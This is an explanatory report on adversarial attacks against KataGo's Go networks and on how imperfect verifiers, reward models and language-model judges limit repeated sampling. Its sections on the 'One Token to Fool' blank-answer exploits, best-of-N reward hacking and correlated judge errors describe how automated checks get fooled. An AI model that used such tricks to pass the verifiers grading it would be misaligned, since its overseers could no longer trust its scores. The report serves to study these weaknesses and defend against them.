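Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, about half its original training, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40 games (17.5%). The attack took more compute per percentage point of win rate than against the unrepaired network, and Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more of the repair training could make KataGo require too much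 compute to exploit.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that hope on networks with more than twice as much of this training. Wu had meanwhile added positions that human players discovered online, which brought the share of specially prepared games to a few tenths of a percent. After another round of retraining, an adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring.

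They also looked for other kinds of attack. They took an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned to build rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network with 6% as much computing power as KataGo had used in training. It found what they call the *gift attack*, which won 91% of games at 512 visits. They estimate that KataGo is superhuman from 64 visits.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly offers two stones. After the adversary captures them, KataGo needs to capture one stone back, but doing so would repeat an earlier board position, which most rule sets forbid to prevent endless games. Without the recapture, a dead group of the adversary's stones becomes alive again. The blunder is odd because KataGo's network trained with this rule and receives a list of the forbidden moves as part of its input. Even without the rule, the gift would have gained KataGo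 nothing, and a human player would not offer it. More search works better against this attack than against the cyclic attacks, and the adversary's win rate drops off at high search budgets.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data. Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against the May 2024 network, and this adversary won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Its rings were longer and larger than the earlier ones.

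### Nine rounds of attack and defence

An attacker can always respond to a single patch, so Tseng and colleagues next trained KataGo and the adversary in turn. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo until its win rate against the latest adversary stopped rising, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's practice games in each round were against the adversary, far more than in Wu's training, and the rest were against itself.

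Each new KataGo, using 256 visits, soon won over 95% of its games against the previous round's adversary. It also kept beating the older ones. However, it rarely won every game, even though those adversaries play terrible Go. The hardening also seems to have made it somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The original network, which had no defence, won 66% of its games against the final version when both used 4,096 visits.

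The ninth adversary still beat the ninth KataGo in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. All nine adversaries had captured rings. The rings differed in position, size and what was inside them. Those differences hardly matter to a human defender, but learning to handle one variant helped KataGo surprisingly little against the next.

A real-world attacker would not have taken part in the nine rounds, so the researchers also trained one that never saw the intermediate defences. It started from the early version without rings and also learned a cyclic attack. It beat the ninth KataGo in 81% of games at 512 visits, though its training used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into that KataGo. The researchers named it the *atari attack* because it leaves many of its stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move.

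At 4,096 visits, though, the atari attack won only 4% of games, and further training did not improve it. The original adversary had won about 96% at the same budget against an undefended KataGo. At 256 visits, nine rounds of defence did not slow the atari attack down. It passed a 60% win rate after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had against the undefended KataGo.

The adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained compare as follows. Computing power is the adversary's total as a share of the defended version's.

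| Defended version | Attack | Computing power | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | gift | 6% | 91% | | |
| December 2023 | cyclic, retrained | 13% | | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | cyclic, larger rings | 9% | | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, ninth adversary | 26% | | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | atari | 5% | 81% | 4% | |

Search appears to protect these networks better than it protected the original. Sixteen times as much search cut the retrained adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version from 65% to 27%, whereas the undefended KataGo still lost 82% of its games at a million visits. One likely reason is that a partly repaired network judges some later positions correctly, so a deeper search can reach accurate evaluations. But against the larger rings, KataGo still lost more than half its games after the same sixteenfold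 increase.

The contest is also less one-sided than the win rates suggest. Over the nine rounds, training adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences to stop known ones. For this reason, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully safe, if someone could find attacks with less computing power. For now, attackers still have the advantage, because they need only one attack that works.

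### Changing the network

All the programs that had lost to the cyclic attack probably used convolutional networks. Each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information needs many layers to cross the board. KataGo also has components that collect information from the whole board, but it might still evaluate a group by building up local information. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence study by the research group FAR.AI, gives this as the reason for trying a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

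Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a vision transformer entirely on games against itself. With 32,768 visits, it reached roughly the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had only played against KataGo's type of network, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After retraining, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The new program misjudged rings even on a small 11×11 board.

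Retraining the adversary for this attack took about 410 GPU-days, in addition to the compute used to train the original adversary. The transformer's own training took 563. The attack's success rules out convolution as the sole cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. An opponent with identical habits never builds a ring to exploit a misjudgement that it shares, so the misjudgement loses no games in training and persists.

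A design that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has done better on one measure. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that this network, ResTNet, cut the error in recognizing circular patterns from 2.58 to 1.07 and the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. It also played better overall. But the attack figures come from 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, not from an adversary retrained against ResTNet. KataGo's defences had looked even better by that standard until someone retrained the adversary.

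### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to misjudge, thanks to examples added by hand. Wu still calls the research problem unsolved. Races between groups can vary in the number of liberties on each side, the number of shared liberties, the size of the eyes and whether a third or fourth group takes part. Training can cover most of the combinations, but Wu expects the network will still misjudge some arrangement with a large enough ring. The blind spot would then be rarer, but anyone willing to search for the remaining arrangements could still exploit it.

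KataGo changed its network design in 2026, releasing transformer networks that AI Sensei, a company that sells computer analysis of Go games, was using by early August. AI Sensei reports much stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. These gains are in ordinary games. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates do not apply to the 2026 networks. But their own transformer also lost, which is a reason not to assume that the new design has fixed the problem.

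A match in Seoul in July 2026 also tested ordinary strength. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, lost the first game badly and then beat KataGo twice, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). Shin started with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours plus extra time. In the second game, Shin opened with a long standard sequence that used up much of the board, then protected his lead. Nothing in either report suggests he used a cyclic attack. Shin needed a two-stone head start to win at normal Go, whereas Pelrine, who knew the blind spot, had beaten an earlier KataGo after giving it nine stones.

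## How far can repeated sampling go when the verifier makes mistakes?

KataGo's search kept missing the cyclic attack partly because the network that proposed the moves also evaluated them. Repeated sampling can avoid this by passing each answer to an outside verifier, such as unit tests. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, extra samples do much more harm on hard problems than on easy ones.

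### A formula for success

Suppose a system samples answers to one problem, submits the first one the verifier accepts, and gives up after N samples. Let p be the chance that a sample is right. Let t be the true acceptance rate, the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and f the false acceptance rate, the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then define

a = t · p

s = a + f · (1 − p)

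Here a is the chance that a sample is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that the verifier accepts it at all. To succeed on the k-th sample, the system needs k − 1 rejections followed by a right answer that the verifier accepts, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) · a. Adding these up for k from 1 to N gives

success = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are right. This is the precision ceiling, and it does not depend on N. The second factor is the chance that the system submits any answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the same formula holds when the system draws all N samples first and then picks an accepted answer at random.

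f is the share of the model's wrong answers to this problem that pass the unit tests. Unit tests normally give the same verdict every time they run on the same program, so running them again will not lower f.

The table shows results for a verifier that accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones (t = 1, f = 0.02), on problems of three difficulty levels.

| Chance that one sample is right | Samples | Right answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | No answer |
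|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 30.0% | 1.4% | 68.6% |
| 30% | 10 | 93.3% | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 100 | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| 5% | 1 | 5.0% | 1.9% | 93.1% |
| 5% | 10 | 37.0% | 14.1% | 48.9% |
| 5% | 100 | 72.4% | 27.5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 97.0% |
| 1% | 10 | 8.8% | 17.3% | 73.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 31.9% | 63.2% | 4.9% |

The same verifier has a precision ceiling of about 96% on the easiest problems, 72% on the middle ones and 34% on the hardest. Sampling replaces refusals with submitted answers, and on the hardest problems about two of every three submitted answers are wrong. In a batch with equal numbers of each kind and 100 samples per problem, the hardest third produces two-thirds of the wrong submissions. If the model can never solve a problem, the ceiling is zero, and after 100 samples the system has submitted a wrong answer 87% of the time. After a refusal, the user would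 at least know that the problem is still open.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a system that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. The system needs 1/s samples on average, or about 3, 14 and 34 for the three kinds of problem. The result also implies that sampling this way improves accuracy over a single unchecked answer by p(1 − p)(t − f)/s, so a verifier helps only if it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

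False rejections usually do less harm than false acceptances. If stricter tests cut both t and f in half, the ceiling stays the same, but the system needs about twice as many samples. If the stricter tests cut f by a larger factor than t, the ceiling rises.

### Short tests checked against long ones

Stroebl and colleagues compared short test suites with the much longer HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, which let them estimate, for each task, what share of the programs that pass the short suite really work. The average of these shares across tasks is the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited samples.

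Some of the accepted errors were simple. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and one model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the short suite contained only whole numbers. Another program sorted number words such as "three" and "one" but dropped repeats, and it also passed the short suite.

A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. As a result, many of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, even with unlimited samples. This happens whenever the stronger model's single-try accuracy is above the weaker model's precision ceiling.

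Most of the gap between weak and strong models came from tasks with poor tests, where fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the short suite were correct. These made up 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks.

The long suites also have faults. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP+ tasks because every program that passed the short suite failed the long one, whichever model had written it. The main cause was a bug in how the long suite compared large numbers. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes the opposite fault in a programming contest benchmark, where a program passed the full test suite but failed on a newly generated input.

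### How many attempts are worth making

If wrong submissions carry no penalty, the formula gives no reason to stop sampling, because the success rate never falls as N grows. Stroebl and colleagues therefore also gave each right submission a reward of 1 and each wrong one a penalty of up to 8, with zero for no submission. When the penalty was four times the reward, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. Across their experiments, the best number was often below ten, even though they did not count computing time.

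The number of attempts worth making is limited because the system doesn't know which problems are hard. It solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so those that remain are mostly hard, and an accepted answer to one of them is more likely to be wrong. If the system knew p for a problem, every attempt would have the same odds of gaining or losing, so it should either keep going or never start.

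Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval shows how fast this happens. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the other 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The first attempt has a 56% chance of producing a correct submission and an 11% chance of a wrong one. If the tests reject the first two attempts, the task is almost certainly hard, and the third attempt has a 15% chance of producing a correct submission and a 21% chance of a wrong one. If a wrong submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

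The best number of attempts varied a lot between models. Wrong submissions rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, so those families could make many more attempts when the penalty for errors was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

The models are old by the standards of late 2026, as even the newest, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024. The formula doesn't depend on the model, but the measured rates and the best number of attempts do.

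### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

In October 2026 Iyengar returned to the same samples and found that the short HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, one of the weakest models, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the tests tended to accept a larger share of wrong programs from the more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between accuracy and false acceptance rate. The pattern also appeared on MBPP+ and in 80,403 programs that Iyengar ran on programming-contest problems.

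Iyengar presents this as a replication, although at first it looks like the opposite of what Stroebl and colleagues found because the two studies divide by different totals. Iyengar measures f, the share of a model's wrong programs that the tests accept, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is one minus the precision ceiling.

A strong model's wrong programs can be more likely to pass the tests than a weak model's, even when a smaller share of its accepted programs are wrong. Assume the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong model 85%. If the tests accept 1.5% of the weak model's wrong programs, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If the tests accept 31% of the strong model's wrong programs, only about 5% of its accepted programs are wrong, because it writes fewer wrong programs in the first place.

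This is likely because a strong model makes few of the crude mistakes that any test would catch, so a larger share of its mistakes are subtle. *Variation in Verification* (2025) similarly reports that when language models judge the answers, errors from stronger generators are harder to detect.

For verifiers that give a score, Iyengar found that the effect came from calibration, meaning where the pass mark sits relative to each generator's scores. In a comparison of two Llama 3.1 models on mathematics problems, 16 of 19 learned scorers passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often when both models faced the same pass mark. The scorers were giving the stronger model higher scores for right and wrong answers alike. When Iyengar set a separate pass mark for each model, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 scorers passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often,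 about what chance would give. Unit tests have no pass mark to adjust, so the only remedy is better tests.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports results for a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote two solutions to each of 540 HumanEval+ and MBPP+ problems after seeing the short test suite for each one. Of the 1,080 solutions, 60 failed the short suite. Another 110 passed it but failed the long, hidden suite, which is about 11% of the 1,020 that passed. If failing either suite makes a solution wrong, 65% of the wrong solutions passed the short one. Showing the model the short tests may have raised this figure, since it could write code to satisfy them.

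The 110 failures came from only 56 problems. For 54 of those problems, both solutions passed the short suite and failed the long one. A blind spot that the tests share with the model would produce this pattern, and resampling does little against it. A model that varied little between runs would produce it too, and two attempts per problem are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Many of the 110 failures may not be real faults. Two language models reviewed them, and both classified 68 as cases where the problem's wording did not settle what the hidden tests required. One of the two models had also run the study. For example, a task may not say what to return for an empty list. Without those cases, about 4% of the accepted solutions were wrong. The disputed cases are faults in the specification, and more testing would not show which behaviour the user wanted.

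### When a model writes the tests

People wrote the short test suites in these studies, but a programmer who asks a model for code often has no tests and might ask the model to write those too. Stroebl and colleagues left open how model-written tests would change their results, but they expected false rejections to become a problem. *VerifierBench* (2026) found many false rejections when GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. The programs accepted only 1,012 of 1,566 correct cases, or 65%.

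If these rejections were random, the system could make up for them by drawing about one and a half times as many samples. But a checker may reject every right answer to a particular problem, in which case t is zero and any answer it accepts is wrong.

Model-written tests can also share the generator's mistake. *Verification Trap* (2026) added a false statement to programming tasks, such as a claim that the input list is already sorted. The models then wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists, the inputs that would expose a program relying on the claim. The false statement therefore makes a wrong program more likely and the tests less likely to catch it.

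### Problems that more samples do not reach

An average success rate can hide how many problems a model almost never solves, and even a perfect verifier helps little with those. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions, 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them with ten attempts at each. Iyengar calculates from the success rates for individual problems that it would solve only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

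Adding a second model has limited benefit because different models fail on many of the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems have a correlation of 0.80, and on 38 of the 128 problems, each model succeeds less than 5% of the time. Splitting the samples between the two models raised success by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

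### Gains with a checker that makes no mistakes

With a perfect verifier, the precision ceiling is 100% on any problem that the model can sometimes solve, and the gains from sampling can be very large. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, replayed stored answers from several open models and checked them against the known solutions. Gemma-2B, which is right on 9% of its attempts at MATH problems, solved 72% of the problems with an average of 64 attempts each. Llama-3-8B went from 27% to 90% with the same average. The system stopped working on each problem once it was solved, which left more attempts for the rest.

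New questions have no answer key, so a common substitute is to submit the most frequent answer among the samples. Iyengar reports that with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this method picks the right answer for only about 43% of MATH problems, even though the samples include a right answer for 98% of them.

A proof checker can replace an answer key without needing the answer in advance. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a model that writes complete proofs independently of one another and has Lean check each one. With up to 2,048 attempts per theorem, it proved 93% of the theorems in MiniF2F-Test, a set of formally stated competition problems. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) reports that an agent working in a loop proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. A proof counted only if Lean accepted it, the theorem's statement had not changed, and it used only axioms from a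 short permitted list. The success formula does not apply to this agent because it did not draw independent samples, but the agent also depended on a checker that very rarely accepts a false proof.

### How small f needs to be

Even an imperfect verifier can be accurate enough that the ceiling doesn't matter in practice. Iyengar proves that after N samples, a false-acceptance rate of f lowers the success rate by at most N · f compared with having no false acceptances. If f is one in a million and the system draws 10,000 samples, the loss is at most one percentage point. The formal ceiling is still zero on a problem the model can never solve, but the system would stop long before reaching it, with only a 1% chance of having submitted a wrong answer. At f = 2%, N · f reaches 1 after just 50 samples, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

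Repeated sampling can produce a useful gain even with ordinary tests as the verifier. On programming-contest problems, Iyengar used the few example tests published with each problem as the verifier and the full set of tests to grade the results. As the budget per problem grew from the equivalent of 4 samples from an 8-billion-parameter model to the equivalent of 256, the success rate rose from 2.9% to 15.3%. On most problems, no wrong programs passed the example tests, but on a few, many did.

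The share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, f, varies so much between problems that a low average can mislead. If f is zero on 98 problems and 100% on two, the average is 2%, but the verifier accepts every wrong answer to those two, so drawing more samples doesn't help there. On the other 98, extra samples do almost no harm.

Showing that f is small also takes a lot of data. If a verifier correctly rejects 1,000 wrong answers in a row, f could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 samples per problem, N · f could then be 0.3, so up to 30% of problems might end in a wrong submission.

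Bae tested how much verifier error repeated sampling can tolerate when a system uses past results to decide where to spend its attempts. The test used Pythia-1.4B, a very weak model, with 16 attempts per problem. With a perfect verifier, the system solved a share of problems 11 percentage points higher when it directed attempts to those a related model had solved more often than when it treated all problems alike. A verifier that wrongly rejected 20% of right answers did not reduce this gain. When the verifier accepted 2% of wrong answers, the gain fell to about 7 points. At 5% it almost vanished, because the system had accepted wrong answers to most of the problems the model could not solve. Pythia-1.4B was right on only 1.3% of its attempts, so at 5% the verifier accepted several wrong answers for every right one.

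## What happens when the verifier is itself a learned model?

Many questions have no unit tests or answer key, so developers train a second model to judge the answers or ask the first model to judge its own. Such a verifier can have blind spots like any other learned model. A system that generates many answers and submits the one its verifier scores highest tends to pick answers the verifier overrates, even when nobody is attacking the system.

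### Kinds of learned verifier

A *reward model* takes a question and an answer and returns a numerical score. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers so that it gives a higher score to the one people preferred in each pair.

Step-by-step scorers rate a solution before it is complete, so a system can abandon a bad line of reasoning early. A *process reward model* estimates whether each step is correct, and an *outcome value model* estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer.

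A *language-model judge* is a language model prompted to assess whether an answer is right. The prompt may include a reference answer, and the model can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

If a learned verifier only accepts or rejects, the formula from the previous section still applies, and extra samples never lower the success rate. They can lower it when the system instead picks the sample with the highest score.

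### The winner's curse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to an auction. The highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth and so pays too much, which economists call the winner's curse.

Suppose ten answers all deserve a score of 6, and the scorer rates each one 2 points too high or 2 points too low with equal chance. Its scores are right on average, but the highest of the ten is 8 in 1,023 of 1,024 cases. Choosing the top-scoring answer does no harm here beyond an inflated score, because the answers are equally good, but it does harm when the largest overestimates fall on bad answers.

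For example, suppose 79% of a model's answers are wrong and score 3, 20% are right and score 8, and 1% are wrong but score 10 because they contain something the scorer overrates. Best-of-N then submits a right answer only if the sample contains at least one right answer and no overrated one, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.79^N. The last column shows the same scorer when the system instead submits the first answer that scores at least 5.

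| Samples | Average top score | Right answer, best-of-N | Right answer, pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 6.6 | 64% | 66% |
| 14 | 8.1 | 83% | 92% |
| 100 | 9.3 | 37% | 95% |
| 300 | 9.9 | 5% | 95% |

The top score keeps rising while the success rate collapses, so someone who watched only the scores would see steady improvement.

Iyengar proves the general version. With a pass mark, success approaches the precision ceiling, while with best-of-N it approaches the share of right answers at the very top of the scorer's range. Either limit can be higher in practice. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, choosing the answer scored highest by a combination of many verifiers was right 86% to 93% of the time, against about 81% for accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, which consists of hard science questions, the same method was right about 43% of the time, worse than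 a single call to a judge.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented the rise-then-fall curve in 2022. They used a fixed reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it, which let them measure true quality as selection for the imitators' scores grew stronger. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recounts that the gap between score and true quality grew along a predictable curve. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slowed the decline, but each round helped less than the one before.

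### Four courses that quality can take

Khalaf and colleagues work out when the decline happens. Rank all the answers a model might give by their score, and let u be an answer's position in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Let r(u) be the true quality of the answers at position u. The expected quality under best-of-N is then

quality(N) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

A larger N puts more weight on the top of the ranking, so its effect depends on whether quality rises or falls with the score at each end. If quality rises at both ends, results improve steadily with more samples. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, results improve and then get worse, as in the example above. With the reverse pattern, they get worse and then improve. If quality falls at both ends, selection makes results worse from the start.

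In the gain-then-loss case, the best N is the one that satisfies

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + N · ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

This means that among the answers best-of-N would submit, true quality is no longer correlated with ln u. A higher score tends to mean a better answer below that N and a worse one above it.

Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. If one answer in 100,000 in the example were right and scored 11, success would rise, fall and then rise again as N grew. Success has a single turning point only if quality changes direction at most once along the ranking. Because N must be at least 1, a single unselected sample can be the best choice when quality peaks low in the ranking.

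Finding the best N requires some measurements of true quality, at least for a one-time calibration. So does *soft best-of-N*, an alternative that chooses among the samples at random but favours those with higher scores. Khalaf and colleagues simulated 60,000 answers and made true quality fall as the score rose only within the top 5% of the ranking. With about 50 or more samples, well-tuned soft best-of-N gave 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the soft method in robot control with 75 candidate actions and found a smaller gain. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations of the safety constraints.

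### When a scorer prunes the search

A system can also use a learned scorer while it is still writing a solution. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this with *beam search*. The generator writes eight possible next steps for each partial solution, the scorer ranks all the results, and the system keeps the best. This repeats until the solutions are complete. The researchers compared the coverage of the finished solutions with that of the same number of independent samples, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators.

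Search was far ahead of independent sampling when each method produced one solution, but behind when each produced 32. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, search with a process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points at one solution, was behind by the time each method had produced 16, and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On the harder MATH problems, independent sampling overtook search with an outcome value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Its lead over search with a process reward model on MATH reached nearly 30 points.

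The deficit was largest on the hardest problems, where guidance should help most. For DeepSeekMath with an outcome value model and 32 solutions, it was 3 points on the easiest MATH problems and 24 on the hardest. It grew to 33 points when the researchers left the hardest problems out of the training data.

The main cause was the scorer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with an outcome value model, the scorer at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. KataGo's tree search can return to a move it first ranked low, but beam search never returns to a partial solution it has discarded. Independent sampling keeps a right answer among the candidates if it produces one, even if such answers are rare.

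Coverage overstates the benefit of independent sampling, though, because the user still has to pick out the right solution. A user who had only the same faulty scorer to choose among 32 solutions would not get the full benefit. The guided search was clearly better for users who want a single solution.

### Judges that accept blank answers

The scorers in these experiments misjudged real attempts at a solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead tested judges on answers with no content, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or the words "Thought process:". The judges also received the correct answer, so they only had to compare the two. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted the empty answers on a set of questions from many subjects. General-Verifier is a model trained specifically to check answers.

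| Answer | General-Verifier | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank space | 27% | 50% | 77% | 9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Comma | 0.1% | 35% | 80% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| "Thought process:" | 17% | 67% | 73% | 29% | 3% | 0.5% |

Larger judges were often easier to fool. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, for example, accepted "Thought process:" on only 12% of the same questions. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help and sometimes made the judge easier to fool. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped a lot.

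A judge's accuracy on real attempts gives little warning of these faults. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) audited seven judges on 14 kinds of empty or superficial answer to 471 mathematics problems. The six whose accuracy on real attempts they measured scored between 93% and 99%, averaged over right and wrong answers. One judge with 98% accuracy accepted a lone "{" on 63% of the problems. The model it was made from was less accurate, at 93%, but accepted "{" on only 13%. Some judges largely avoided these faults. xVerify, a small judge, accepted each of the 14 kinds on at most 0.4% of problems, and Qwen3.6-35B, the newest judge in the audit, accepted essentially only one kind.

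Generators almost never write such answers when attempting a problem. Lyu and colleagues found 19 among 174,760 responses from an untrained copy of their generator, or about one in 9,200. A best-of-N system would likely need thousands of samples per question to produce one. The fault therefore does very little harm in ordinary use, but an attacker can submit a blank answer on the first try. The fault also becomes dangerous when developers train a generator on the judge's verdicts, which a later section covers.

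Zhao, Liu and colleagues greatly reduced the fault by retraining the judges. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten test strings, even though the added data did not contain them, and their ordinary accuracy did not suffer. The larger of the two judges still accepted a lone comma on 5% of the questions in one general-reasoning set. The researchers did not search for new strings that would fool the retrained judges, so an adaptive attacker might still find some.

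### Judges that make the same mistakes

Replacing one unreliable judge with several may not help, because their most common verdict can also be wrong, just as a model's most frequent answer to a MATH problem often was. In Iyengar's data, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

A majority vote reinforces the verdict that most judges would give, even when that verdict is wrong. Suppose each judge accepts a right answer 90% of the time and a certain kind of wrong answer 30% of the time. If right and wrong answers are equally common, 75% of the answers that a single judge accepts are right. Using the majority of nine independent verdicts raises this to 91%. Now suppose the wrong answers are more convincing and each judge accepts them 70% of the time. Then 56% of the answers that a single judge accepts are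 right, but with a majority of nine this falls to 53%, because the majority accepts 90% of the wrong answers along with nearly all the right ones.

Iyengar gives the exact condition for this. Let T₁ and F₁ be the chances that one verdict accepts a right and a wrong answer, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the chances for a majority of k verdicts. The larger panel lowers the precision ceiling if and only if

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

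In other words, more judges do harm when they raise acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of right ones.

Real judges met this condition on only one of the two benchmarks. On MATH-500, going from one verdict to nine raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% (a factor of 1.05) and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% (a factor of 1.03). The ceiling fell slightly on 61% of the problems, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. On GPQA, the larger panel accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and the share of questions solved with 64 samples rose by 4.8 percentage points. A developer would need labelled examples from their own task to know which case applies.

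Two studies from 2026 express the overlap as an effective number of judges. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39, which makes a panel of nine worth 2.2. With that correlation, no number of further judges would bring the panel above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would all have failed together on less than one item in the whole test. Over half of these shared errors consisted of seeing a contradiction where the correct label was something else, so the panel had a blind spot that a person could name.

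In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Choosing judges from different model families or prompting them in different styles did not remove their shared errors.

### What self-checking can achieve

The most favourable results come from a system in which the same model wrote and checked the answers. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 answers to each question and check the promising ones 50 times each. In each check, the model rewrote the answer as a structured proof, looked for errors and gave a verdict. When the best answers had nearly equal scores, the model compared them in pairs. The table shows the number of questions answered correctly.

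| Benchmark | Questions | One answer | Most frequent of 200 | Best-scoring of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 |

On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 answers was right. The most common answer appeared 124 times and was wrong. The verifier gave the right answer a score of 98% and no other answer more than 76%, so the system picked the right one.

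When Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi looked only at questions where at least one sample was right, the system picked a right answer more often as the number of samples grew, even though one would expect more candidates to give the checker more chances to go wrong. They explain that a larger sample is more likely to contain a right answer with clean reasoning, which is easier to verify than a right answer with muddled reasoning. In Khalaf and colleagues' terms, quality was still rising at the top of the ranking, at least up to 200 samples.

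These gains depended on how the model checked. Comparing answers helped because disagreements show where an error might be. Without the pairwise comparisons, self-checking on MATH did slightly worse than picking the most frequent answer. Even with its best prompt, the model rejected 14% of right answers and accepted 17% of wrong ones on hard MATH problems. On a set of difficult cases left over from the experiments, GPT-4o with a plain prompt caught only 31% of wrong answers, and o1-preview caught 69%. Both models date from 2024.

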